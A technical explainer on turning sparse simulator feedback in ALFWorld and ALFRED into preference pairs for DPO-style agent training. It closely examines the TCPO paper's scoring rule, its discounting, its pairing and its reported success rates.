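# Building preference pairs from partial task progress when an environment gives no reward function

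## How an environment's feedback becomes a preference pair

In preference training, a developer takes two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to favour outputs like the better one. For chat models, people usually do the marking. Developers also use the method on agents, which are models that take many actions in a row in an environment such as a simulated kitchen. A program can mark an agent's outputs, but only once someone has decided how to turn the environment's feedback into a score, and that feedback often contains little information.

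### What a simulator reports

Suppose a simulated household robot must find a mug, pick it up, chill it in the fridge and put it in a cabinet. After each action the simulator returns an observation, which may be a camera image or a line of text, and it may also report whether it accepted the action. AI2-THOR's *environment state*, a documentation page for a simulator of furnished rooms, lists a success flag for the last action, an error message, and facts about every object, including whether it is hot, cold or at room temperature and what it sits in. A failed action leaves the room unchanged. None of the listed fields is a reward.

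Feedback from text versions can be vaguer. In ALFWorld, a household environment with a text version and a visual one, the reply "Nothing happens" covers both failed actions and actions that change nothing (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). A developer who reads only that reply can't tell an illegal move from a pointless one.

Some environments also report progress. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household tasks, splits each task into goal-conditions and counts how many hold at the end. Putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four: a potato is in slices, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and moves a cold slice to the counter gets 2/4, or 50%. Task success is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) still reports the fraction of conditions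 met on ALFRED as a sign of partial progress. Under the ALFWorld paper's slightly different count, the mug task would have three conditions: some object is cold, a mug is in a cabinet, and a cold mug is in a cabinet.

A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, and none of these reports does that. An observation contains no number. The acceptance flag comes at every step but doesn't measure usefulness, since a robot can open and close the fridge repeatedly without having an action rejected. Progress describes the state of the room, stays the same for many steps at a time, and can fall if the robot takes the mug back out. The success signal applies only to the whole task.

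A developer can build a reward from any of these reports. *DAIL* (2025) gives 1 for success and 0 for failure on ALFRED's navigation subgoals. But the developer then has to choose the numbers, and combining several reports also means deciding what each condition is worth, when to reward it, and how much to penalize a rejected action. Rewarding only completion has its own problem, because an agent that never finishes a task, for whatever reason, receives only zero reward. *ALFWorld* tried reinforcement learning with a reward on completion, and the agent made no meaningful progress. The paper attributes this to the agent having to write its actions word by word, which made it very unlikely to produce a valid one at random, so the result isn't a clean test of sparse rewards.

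### Attempts, returns and discounting

An attempt, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end or step limit. Where rewards exist, the attempt's return is their sum, usually with later rewards shrunk. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h)$$

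Here $\tau$ is the attempt, $H$ its number of steps, $s_h$ and $a_h$ the state and action at step $h$, and $r$ the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every earlier step. If the only reward is 1 on completion and $\gamma$ is 0.95, an attempt that finishes with its tenth action has a return of about 0.63, and one that finishes with its thirtieth has a return of about 0.23. Without discounting, both returns would be 1.

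The sum can also start at a later step, with the discount counted from there. It then gives the return that followed a particular action. This is a crude form of credit assignment, in which actions close to the success get more credit than early ones.

### Sampling, scoring and pairing

The developer first samples several attempts at the same task from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. A scoring rule then gives each attempt a number, called its trajectory score. The developer pairs the attempts, labels the higher-scoring attempt in each pair "preferred" and the other "rejected", and trains the model on the pairs.

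For the mug task, an illustrative rule might be 50 times the share of conditions met, minus 1 for each rejected action. (Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TCPO*, use the same factor of 50 in a rule for ALFWorld.) Five attempts could come out like this:

| Attempt | Conditions met | Rejected actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: puts a cold mug in the cabinet | 3 of 3 | 0 | 50 |
| B: does the same, with some fumbling | 3 of 3 | 3 | 47 |
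| C: chills a mug, leaves it on the counter | 1 of 3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| D: puts a warm mug in the cabinet | 1 of 3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| E: opens drawers until the step limit | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

Five attempts form ten pairs. C and D tie, which leaves nine usable pairs. If the developer scored by the success signal alone, A would tie with B, and C, D and E would tie at zero, leaving six usable pairs.

### The training step

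The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every option has a hidden strength and that the stronger option wins a comparison more often, though not always. For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$, with strengths given by a reward $r$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is

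$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Before DPO, the standard procedure was to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second problem has a known solution. For any reward function, the best model $\pi_r$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

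$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible outputs, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two outputs to the same prompt it cancels, and what remains is a loss the developer can compute directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

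Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the preferred output, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares the probabilities the two models give an output, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model in training to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drift acts only through the reference model, with no separate term.

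At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. A pair changes the model more when the model has the order wrong than when it has the order right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

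The DPO derivation is for single replies, but an agent's attempt is a long exchange with an environment. Khorasani and colleagues, in their own, related loss, treat the attempt as one large output and multiply together the probabilities of the agent's actions. They note that existing theory for DPO covers only one-step choices and environments in which an action always has the same effect, so its guarantee does not apply to a kitchen with any randomness. Jiao and colleagues instead compare two outputs at a single step, and define their pairs so that both outputs follow the same history. Without a shared history, the $Z$ terms would differ and would not cancel.

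### What a ranking throws away

The trajectory score determines which attempt is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but it does not appear in the loss. In the table, A scores 50, B scores 47 and E scores 0, yet the pairs (A, B) and (A, E) carry the same label. How strongly each pair affects the training update depends on the model's own probabilities, not on the difference in scores.

Human labels preserve more information about how close two outputs are. Under Bradley-Terry, people who compare two nearly equal outputs will disagree, and the split in their votes indicates how close the outputs were. A scoring rule gives the same pair the same label every time, whether the outputs differ by three rejected actions or by a penalty of a thousandth of a point. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two outputs, however wide it already is. Khorasani and colleagues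 mention that DPO tends to produce near-deterministic models, and one-sided labels seem likely to make that worse.

Ties also lose information. C and D failed for different reasons, one without the cabinet and the other without the fridge, but the rule can't rank them. Progress readings produce many ties because they are coarse. ALFRED's tasks have 2.55 goal-conditions on average, so most attempts land on one of a few values. Khorasani and colleagues build pairs from a learned estimate of each action's future return, and their rule prefers the second action unless the first has a strictly higher estimate. This hardly matters with finely graded estimates, where exact ties should be rare. On scores that come in thirds, their rule would create preferences between attempts with equal scores.

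Some variants of DPO can use ties and the size of reward gaps, both of which plain DPO ignores. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) concerns a version that admits ties. Jiao and colleagues describe OPTune, a 2024 method with a weighted DPO loss that concentrates on pairs with larger reward gaps.

A developer who uses scores only to rank attempts doesn't need to be very precise about how much each condition is worth, as long as the order is right. Suppose one agent completes the mug task half the time and otherwise scores 0, while another always chills the mug and leaves it on the counter. If the score is used as a reward, the first agent has the higher average, 25 against 16.7. But if the developer gives partial work more credit and raises 16.7 to 30, the second agent comes out ahead, and reinforcement learning on that reward would favour an agent that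 never finishes. The same change would leave every preference pair in the table as it was. Group-relative training would still be affected, because it compares each score with the average of its group.

The scores can rank attempts in the wrong order, though. Under the illustrative rule, a completed task with 34 rejected actions scores 16, just below attempt C, which completed nothing.

### Pairs from failed attempts

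If all the attempts at a task fail, they all score zero on success, and no pair can be built from them. This is normal with a weak agent. ALFRED's baseline model in 2019 completed 2.1% of the test tasks in rooms it had seen in training. At that rate, if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, eight attempts at a task would all fail about 84% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so failures are concentrated on the hard ones and the figure is higher. Pairs based on success alone would then come mostly from tasks the agent can already sometimes do.

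Jiao and colleagues present pairing as a remedy for sparse rewards because even an attempt with zero return can serve as the rejected half of a pair. The pair still needs something better as its preferred half. When nothing better is available, the developer needs a finer measure than success, and the main attraction of progress is that it provides one. The same ALFRED model met 7.4% of goal-conditions on average. Completed tasks account for 2.1 percentage points of that, so the other 5.3 came from failed attempts. A progress score could rank the failed attempts that met some conditions above those that met none.

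The usefulness of such a ranking depends on why the conditions held. ALFRED also tested a model that received no instructions. It completed 0.2% of the same tasks but still met 5.0% of the goal-conditions, which the paper attributes to its tendency to interact with objects familiar from training. At least some partial progress is therefore luck, and a pair built on it trains the agent to repeat the lucky behaviour. Even when the progress is real, the preferred attempt is still a failure, and the loss makes it more likely relative to a worse one.

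## TCPO on ALFWorld: scoring an attempt by success and invalid actions

Jiao and colleagues developed TCPO for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and tested it mainly on ALFWorld. They score an attempt by giving 50 points for completing the task and subtracting 1 for an invalid action. They say they needed such a rule because ALFWorld provides no reward function, but this is only partly right. The paper also describes the rule in several ways, which would not all rank the same attempts in the same order.

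### Tasks, modes and lists of allowed actions

ALFWorld takes six types of task from ALFRED. Shridhar and colleagues explain that it leaves out tasks involving slicing or portable containers such as bowls.

| Task type | What the agent must do | Training tasks | Test tasks, familiar rooms | Test tasks, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Put an object in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
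| Examine in Light | Look at an object under a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object, then place it | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object, then place it | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Chill an object, then place it | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects in a given place | 813 | 24 | 17 |

The chilled mug example in the previous section is a Cool & Place task, one of ALFWorld's six task types. All six begin with a search for the object, which often means opening drawers and cabinets one at a time. An agent can therefore act sensibly for many steps before it meets any condition of its task.

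The official repository from Shridhar and colleagues offers text, image, and hybrid versions of the environment. In the text version, the agent reads a description of what is in front of it and writes commands such as "go to fridge 1" or "cool mug 1 with fridge 1". The image version shows the agent a rendered room, and the underlying actions are robot movements such as moving ahead, rotating left, and picking up an object. A separate controller translates text commands into these movements, and a single command can require a long series of them.

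In TCPO, the model receives an image and a text description of the scene, and it answers with a text command. Its prompt also lists the admissible actions, which are the commands the environment will accept in the current state. In the sample prompt that Jiao and colleagues print, the task is to put a cool mug in a cabinet, and the agent stands in front of an open cabinet. The list has 49 entries, of which 33 send the agent to another place in the kitchen and 11 pick up something from the cabinet. The other five are "open cabinet 1", "close cabinet 1", "inventory", "look" and "examine cabinet 1".

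An admissible action can still be pointless, since the list includes opening cabinet 1, which is already open. But an agent that can read the list can avoid inadmissible actions by copying one of the entries. The original ALFWorld agent worked without a list, so its rejected commands could reflect a wrong belief about the room. In TCPO, a penalty for a rejected command is more likely to reflect a failure to follow the prompt.

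### Does ALFWorld provide a reward?

Jiao and colleagues write that ALFWorld "does not provide a reward function during interactions" and reports only whether the task has succeeded and how far it has progressed. But every step in the repository's example code returns "scores", which sound like a reward, along with observations, a marker for finished games, and further information.

In the text version, these scores come from TextWorld, the engine that runs the games. TextWorld's documentation defines them as the total points accumulated so far in each game, so a developer who wanted a reward for one step would have to subtract the previous total from the current one. What earns points depends on the game.

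Code written by ALFWorld users indicates that the environment gives points only for completing a task. AgentFly's *ALFWorld Episode Reward*, a documentation page for a third-party training tool, shows a function that reads the score from the environment. The example results are 0.0 and, for a completed task, 1.0. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.alfworld.alfworld_workflow* is a similar wrapper that keeps the environment's score only if the game ended. If the agent is still going after 30 steps, the wrapper records −0.1, a value its developers chose. This is weaker evidence than ALFWorld's own game files would be, but both wrappers are consistent with a score that stays at zero until the task is complete.

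So the text version does have a reward function, which gives 1 to the action that completes the task and 0 to every other action. The claim by Jiao and colleagues is strictly wrong here but close enough in practice, because these scores carry the same information as the success signal and don't help a developer tell one failed attempt from another.

TextWorld can report more on request through optional fields listed in its source code, including whether the player has won, the maximum score, the admissible commands and an "intermediate reward". The last field may not contain anything informative in ALFWorld's games.

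The claim is harder to defend for the image version, which runs on ALFRED's simulator. After each step, *eval_task.py*, a copy of ALFRED's evaluation script, fetches a "transition reward" and adds it to a running total. It also fetches the goal conditions met. The simulator can therefore compute a transition reward, though it is less clear whether ALFWorld passes it on to an agent.

Shridhar and colleagues report the share of goal-conditions met for their runs in the visual environment, but only the success rate for their runs in text. The two measures differ substantially. Their main agent, trained jointly on all six task types, completed 19% of the visual tasks in familiar rooms and met 31% of the goal-conditions. In new rooms, it completed 10% of the tasks and met 20% of the conditions.

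According to a comment in the repository's example code, the admissible-action list is not available in the pure image version, yet TCPO's prompt combines the list with an image. The list might come from a text game running in parallel, or from code that the TCPO developers or their predecessors added. Either would work because the text and image versions describe the same room, but this is a guess. Installing the image version and reading its standard outputs is unlikely to be enough to reproduce TCPO's rule.

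### The rule and its likely source

Jiao and colleagues print the preference score for a trajectory as

$$P = 50 \times \text{success rate} - \mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}$ is 1 if the action is not in the admissible list and 0 otherwise. They describe the penalty as a way to reject illegal actions "given the same success rate", which suggests a tie-breaker: success should decide first, and validity should matter only between attempts with the same result.

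The numbers almost certainly come from Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RL4VLM, is the main baseline for TCPO, and the sample prompt with the cool mug appears in both papers with the same kettle, wine bottle and stove knobs on the cabinet. Zhai and colleagues wrote a reward for each step of an ALFWorld task:

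$$r_t = 50\cdot\mathbb{1}\{s_{t+1}=g_{\text{task}}\} + \mathbb{1}\{s_{t+1}=g_{\text{sub}}\} - \mathbb{1}\{a_t\notin\mathcal{A}_{\text{adm}}(s_t)\}$$

Each $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in its braces is true and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 50 points for an action that completes the task ($g_{\text{task}}$) and 1 point for reaching a subgoal ($g_{\text{sub}}$), and it loses 1 point for an action outside the admissible set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adm}}$. Reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards.

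TCPO keeps the 50 points for success and the −1 for invalid actions but drops the point for subgoals. The omission is odd, since TCPO's developers complain about sparse feedback. Zhai and colleagues had written their own reward for ALFWorld, so the lack of a ready-made one had not prevented training on it with reinforcement learning.

Their formula is also ambiguous about how often a subgoal earns a point. Read literally, it gives a point whenever the next state matches a subgoal, so an agent that stood still holding a cold mug could collect a point at every step. They describe rewarding the agent "upon reaching subgoals", and one point per subgoal is the more sensible reading.

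The penalty also depends on how the code handles an answer with no readable action. Zhai and colleagues replace such an answer with a random legal action, so under their reward garbled text would go unpenalized, while a clearly written but inadmissible command would lose a point. (They also say the replacement applies whenever the output contains no legal action. If that were literally so, no inadmissible action would ever reach the environment and the penalty would never apply.) Under TCPO's rule as printed, a garbled command should count as invalid because it is not in the admissible list, unless the code replaces it first. A developer who counts invalid actions has to decide whether to count them before or after the replacement.

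### What the description leaves open

The score for a single attempt includes a "success rate", which is safer to read as binary, so that an attempt earns either 0 or 50 points for success. The appendix by Jiao and colleagues says that the environment returns 0 for failure and 1 for success, and that the success term is "0 or 1 in hard mode". That phrase implies an easier mode with values in between, but the paper doesn't describe one. The main text is more ambiguous because it introduces the rule right after mentioning that ALFWorld returns the task's progress, which could mean that the 50 points scale with the share of the task completed.

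The penalty has at least three possible meanings. As printed, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}$ concerns one action, while $P$ scores a whole trajectory. The penalty could be one point for every invalid action, as in the RL4VLM reward, or a single point if the attempt contains any invalid action. It could also be a fraction, since the appendix describes the second component of the score as the "proportion of legal actions". The same sentence of the appendix adds that attempts with more legal actions are preferred, other things being equal. If that meant the number of legal actions rather than their share, a slow success would be preferred to a quick one only because it was longer.

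Discounting enters only in words. Jiao and colleagues set gamma to 0.99 and write that they compute scores with a method similar to the weighting of returns in reinforcement learning, so as to divide credit among the steps of an attempt. They print no formula for this. The following is a reconstruction. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the action at step $t$ completes the task, and let $v_t$ be 1 if that action is invalid. The score of an attempt with $T$ steps, discounted from the first step, would be

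$$P(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(50\,c_t - v_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is just 50 for success minus the number of invalid actions. But TCPO compares outputs at single steps, so it needs a score for each step. The natural candidate, again a reconstruction, is the return from step $t$ on:

$$P_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,(50\,c_k - v_k)$$

At step 1 the two formulas agree.

It is also unclear which attempts go into a pair. Jiao and colleagues define a TCPO pair as outputs that share a history, but they also write that they sample complete attempts and construct pairs "based on the six task types", and their printed loss gives each output its own history. Two Cool & Place tasks can involve different objects in different kitchens. If the code pairs attempts across such tasks, an attempt may be preferred only because its task was easier, and the cancellation behind the DPO loss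 no longer holds exactly. The example below uses four attempts at one task, which avoids this problem.

### Four attempts at the mug task

In this invented example, an agent makes four attempts to put a cool mug in a cabinet, with TCPO's limit of 50 steps.

- **A** succeeds at step 20 and makes 3 invalid actions on the way.
- **B** succeeds at step 35 with no invalid actions.
- **C** finds the mug and cools it but never gets it into the cabinet. It runs out of steps with 5 invalid actions.
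- **D** issues the command "look" 50 times.

"Look" is on the admissible list, so D gets no penalty. The table applies the different readings of the rule. Its first five rows are reconstructions, and the last row uses the RL4VLM reward without discounting, assuming that taking the mug and cooling it are the only subgoals and that each earns its point once.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D | Order, best first |
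|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for success, minus 1 per invalid action | 47 | 50 | −5 | 0 | B, A, D, C |
| The same, discounted from the first step (gamma 0.99) | 38.3 to 38.8 | 35.5 | −4.9 to −3.1 | 0 | A, B, D, C |
| 50 for success, minus 1 if there is any invalid action | 49 | 50 | −1 | 0 | B, A, D, C |
| 50 for success, minus the share of invalid actions | 49.85 | 50 | −0.1 | 0 | B, A, D, C |
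| 50 × share of goal-conditions met, minus 1 per invalid action | 47 | 50 | 11.7 | 0 | B, A, C, D |
| RL4VLM reward with subgoals | 49 | 52 | −3 | 0 | B, A, D, C |

The discounted row gives ranges because an early invalid action lowers the score more than a late one. A's success adds $50 \times 0.99^{19}$, or 41.3. Three invalid actions at the very start subtract $1 + 0.99 + 0.98$, or 2.97, which leaves 38.3. If they come just before the end, they subtract about 2.5. B's success adds $50 \times 0.99^{34}$, or 35.5, and nothing is subtracted.

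Discounting reverses the order of A and B. Both attempts succeeded, so without discounting B wins the tie-break because it made fewer invalid actions. With discounting, A gains almost 6 points by finishing 15 steps sooner, and it would have to start with six invalid actions to fall behind B. A developer may well want this, since a household robot that makes three invalid actions and finishes in 20 steps is arguably better than one that takes 35. But speed is then a third criterion that the printed rule omits, and it is usually stronger than validity. A small change in gamma can also reverse the result, since A still leads at 0.995 but B leads at 0.996.

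C and D are a more troubling pair. C did a good part of the task and D did nothing, yet D wins under every binary reading. The rule gives C no credit for the cold mug. C would have tied with D at zero if it had made no invalid actions, and a single one is enough to put it behind. The step scores have the same defect. C's step scores are negative up to and including its last invalid action, while D's are zero. If C cools the mug before that action, the output that cooled the mug scores lower than an output of "look".

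Restoring the subgoal points still leaves C below D, because C gains only 2 points and ends at −3. Discounting doesn't change the ranking either. Even if C earned both subgoal points in its first two steps and took all five invalid actions in its last five, it would score about −1.1. Without discounting, each subgoal would have to be worth more than 2.5 points for C to overtake D. In general, when a subgoal earns 1 point and an invalid action loses 1, each invalid action cancels the credit for one subgoal.

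A score that rises with each goal-condition met puts C ahead, because C meets one of the mug task's three conditions, which is worth 16.7 points before penalties. For this pair, the choice between scoring success and scoring progress therefore matters more than how invalid actions are counted. That choice would also come up often in training, because even the finished TCPO agent failed about three quarters of its tasks. Most pairs drawn from such an agent's attempts would contain two failures, which the binary rule can separate only by their invalid actions.

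### Can a failure outrank a success?

If invalid actions serve only as a tie-breaker, a successful attempt should always rank above a failed one, however many invalid actions it contains. This holds for only some versions of the rule.

If the penalty is the share of actions that were invalid, or a single point for the whole attempt, it can never exceed 1, so a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one. If each invalid action deducts a point, the margin is smaller, but a successful attempt still scores higher. An attempt has at most 50 steps, and the action that completes the task must be valid because the environment doesn't carry out inadmissible actions. A successful attempt therefore contains at most 49 invalid actions and scores at least 1, while a failed attempt scores at most 0.

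The guarantee depends on the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent could make 51 invalid actions, then complete the task, and score −1, which is less than D gets for looking around. The 50 and the −1 preserve the guarantee only because the limit is also 50, so a developer who copies them into an environment with longer tasks should check that it still holds. The guarantee also fails when the 50 points scale with progress, as the illustrative rule in the previous section showed.

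Discounting breaks it even with the limit of 50. A success at the last step is worth $50 \times 0.99^{49}$, or about 30.6. If the attempt opens with $n$ invalid actions, their total cost is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.99^{k} = 100\,(1 - 0.99^{n})$$

For $n = 36$, the penalties total about 30.4 and the attempt scores 0.2, just above D. For $n = 37$, they total about 31.1 and the attempt scores −0.5. An agent that wastes 37 steps on invalid commands, recovers, and completes the mug task in the remaining 13 steps would rank below an agent that only looks around. This is because the penalties come early and keep nearly their full weight, while the reward for success comes late and loses almost 40% of its value.

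This is an extreme case. No number of invalid actions can cause the reversal if the attempt succeeds by step 41, and agents that recover after 37 rejected commands must be rare. They are conceivable, though. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, because the reply to a failed action gives it no new information. The damage is also limited if TCPO scores each step by what follows it, because only the first step of the attempt with 37 invalid actions then has a negative score. By the second step, one penalty is in the past and the success is one step closer, so the score is positive from there on.

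The step scores can also favor an invalid action over a valid one. Suppose A's third and last invalid action comes at step 10. Its step score is $50 \times 0.99^{10} - 1$, or 44.2, because the success at step 20 counts towards it. B's valid action at step 10 scores 38.9, because B succeeds 25 steps later. If the two outputs form a pair, A's invalid command is preferred, and training makes it more likely relative to B's valid one. But the invalid command only wasted a step, so A must have succeeded sooner for other reasons. Those other differences should average out over many attempts that branch from the same history, but a single pair compares just two attempts. Without discounting, B's action would have been preferred, with a score of 50 against 49.

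## TCPO on ALFWorld: what the training results show

TCPO's agent completed 26.7% of its ALFWorld tasks, compared with 20.0% for RL4VLM, the reinforcement learning baseline. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the scoring rule, because TCPO also changes the loss in two ways and no experiment varies the rule itself.

### Which outputs the loss compares

At each step the model writes some reasoning and then an action, and a preference pair consists of two such outputs. Jiao and colleagues define a pair as two outputs with the same history, but neither their loss nor their pseudocode requires the histories to match. The pseudocode draws a past attempt at random from a buffer and loops over the other attempts "which can be paired with" it, but includes no test for which ones qualify.

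Complete attempts rarely fit the definition, because two attempts at one task start from the same observation but share a history only until their actions first differ. To get two continuations from a later point, a developer would have to return the simulator to that state and sample again, and the paper describes no such procedure.

Pairing outputs from different histories can give credit to the wrong action. Suppose that at step 10 one agent already holds a cold mug. It examines the cabinet for no reason, then puts the mug inside and succeeds. Another agent has only just found a mug. It correctly picks the mug up but later runs out of steps. If these step-10 outputs form a pair, the pointless examination becomes the preferred output because the first agent was already closer to finishing. With a shared history, both agents would have been in the same position before step 10.

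The derivation has the same weakness. For an agent, the prompt is the history, and DPO's $\beta \log Z$ term is a kind of average of the scores available from that point on. Jiao and colleagues omit this term, which is harmless only if the two outputs have the same history. If the histories differ, omitting it amounts to assuming that every situation is equally promising, so examining the cabinet gets credit for the first agent's head start.

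### Weighting the reasoning and constraining the action

Jiao and colleagues want training to concentrate on the reasoning, since the action is supposed to follow from it. Zhai and colleagues, who developed RL4VLM, worried instead that the reasoning would have too much influence. In their ALFWorld samples, the reasoning had an average log-probability of −20.3 and the action only −0.4, so the reasoning would dominate any update that used the sum of the two, even though only the action reaches the environment. They therefore multiplied the reasoning's log-probability by a factor between 0.2 and 0.5.

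TCPO keeps the reasoning at full size and uses the action's probability as a weight:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,p_w\log q_w-\beta\,p_l\log q_l\big)\big],\qquad q=\frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a,u\mid\tau)}$$

Here $u$ is the reasoning, $a$ the action, $\tau$ the history before them, and $p$ the probability of the action given the reasoning. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected outputs. If the reasoning leads almost certainly to the action, $p$ is near 1 and that side of the comparison counts in full, while at $p=0.5$ it counts half. The rationale is that an action chosen nearly at random is poor evidence about the reasoning that came before it.

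Jiao and colleagues present the weighted loss as an approximation to the unweighted one, accurate when $p$ is close to 1. They support this with a plot in which the action probabilities cluster near 1 under TCPO and spread more widely, with some below 0.9, without the weighting. The argument is awkward because the approximation is accurate only when the probabilities are close to 1, and the weights then barely change the loss. The weighting might still matter early in training, before the probabilities rise, but the plot pools all the sampled attempts, so it doesn't show whether it does.

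The other addition is a consistency constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TCPO}}=\tilde{\mathcal{L}}+\kappa\,\big\lVert\pi_\theta(a_w\mid u_w)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid u_w)\big\rVert_2$$

The constraint penalizes the model for changing how likely the preferred action is, given the reasoning, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Jiao and colleagues found that after 2,000 training steps without the constraint, the model often wrote plausible reasoning and then an unrelated, invalid action. The constraint only keeps the step from reasoning to action close to what the reference model would do, so the action can still be wrong.

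### The success rates

Jiao and colleagues started with LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. They trained it for one pass on 45,000 supervised samples generated by GPT-4, then ran 2,000 to 3,000 online sampling steps, with five random seeds. They compared TCPO with plain DPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm in RL4VLM), and D3PO, a stepwise method related to DPO for image generators.

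| Method | ALFWorld, average success | GymCards, average success |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.8% | 31.5% |
| PPO | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| D3PO | 22.1% | 35.6% |
| TCPO | 26.7% | 42.9% |

The GymCards column is hard to trust because the paper reports two different PPO scores. Another table and the main text give 42.7%, which is the mean of the four games in that table. TCPO's lead over PPO on GymCards is therefore either 10.1 points or 0.2, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

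The ALFWorld figures for PPO agree with each other, but they come from a reproduction. The original RL4VLM result was 22%, and using it would cut TCPO's lead from 6.7 points to under 5. Jiao and colleagues also had no separate test set. They measured success after each update on the tasks the agent attempted during training, so the figures don't show how the agent would do on new tasks or in new rooms.

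The number of attempts behind these figures is also unclear. If a sampling step is one action, as the limit of 50 sampling steps per attempt suggests, 3,000 steps amount to only 60 full-length attempts per seed. TCPO's rates for the six task types all match fractions with denominators of 17 or less, such as 5/12 for Pick & Place, 3/11 for Pick Two & Place and 1/17 for Cool & Place. Only about a tenth of percentages with one decimal place match such a fraction, which suggests that each rate comes from few attempts, though this evidence is circumstantial. With 100 attempts, a rate of 26.7% would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, nearly as large as TCPO's lead over D3PO. The tables have no error bars.

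Jiao and colleagues also claim better sample efficiency. TCPO needed 400 steps on average to reach 18% success, compared with 580 for DPO and 650 for PPO. To reach 20%, TCPO needed 620 steps, DPO 670 and PPO 810, so TCPO's lead over DPO shrank from 180 steps to 50. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. DPO reaches 20% here but averages 18.8% in the main comparison, which may mean that it peaked and then declined. The settings also call for 1,000 samples before training starts, so a "step" here probably isn't one sampled action.

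### Can the scoring rule take the credit?

The supervised model scored 17.7% before any online training, a figure Jiao and colleagues took from the RL4VLM paper. DPO scored 18.8%. The paper doesn't state whether DPO trained on pairs ranked by the same rule as TCPO's, but this seems likely. If so, using the rule with an ordinary preference loss added only about one point, and most of TCPO's improvement would come from its changes to the loss.

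The ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method, point the same way:

| What varied | Setting | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Components of the loss | Weighting only | 23.0% |
| | Constraint only | 23.1% |
| | One after the other | 24.5% |
| | Both together | 26.7% |
| Weight of the constraint, $\kappa$ | 0.001 | 13.3% |
| | 0.01 | 20.8% |
| | 0.1 | 26.7% |
| | 1 | 18.8% |

Varying $\kappa$ alone changes the success rate by 13.4 points, twice the gap between TCPO and PPO. With the weakest constraint, the agent does worse than the supervised model it started from. A developer who tried only $\kappa=0.001$ might have concluded that preference training on this rule was harmful.

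The two sets of ablations are inconsistent, though. According to the text, the $\kappa$ experiments used the loss without the weighting. In that case, $\kappa=0.1$ should match the constraint-only result of 23.1%, but it gives 26.7%. If the experiments used the full loss instead, $\kappa=0.001$ should come close to the weighting-only result of 23.0%, because it nearly removes the constraint, but it gives 13.3%. Noise of several points could explain part of the mismatch, but it would also weaken the evidence that each component helps.

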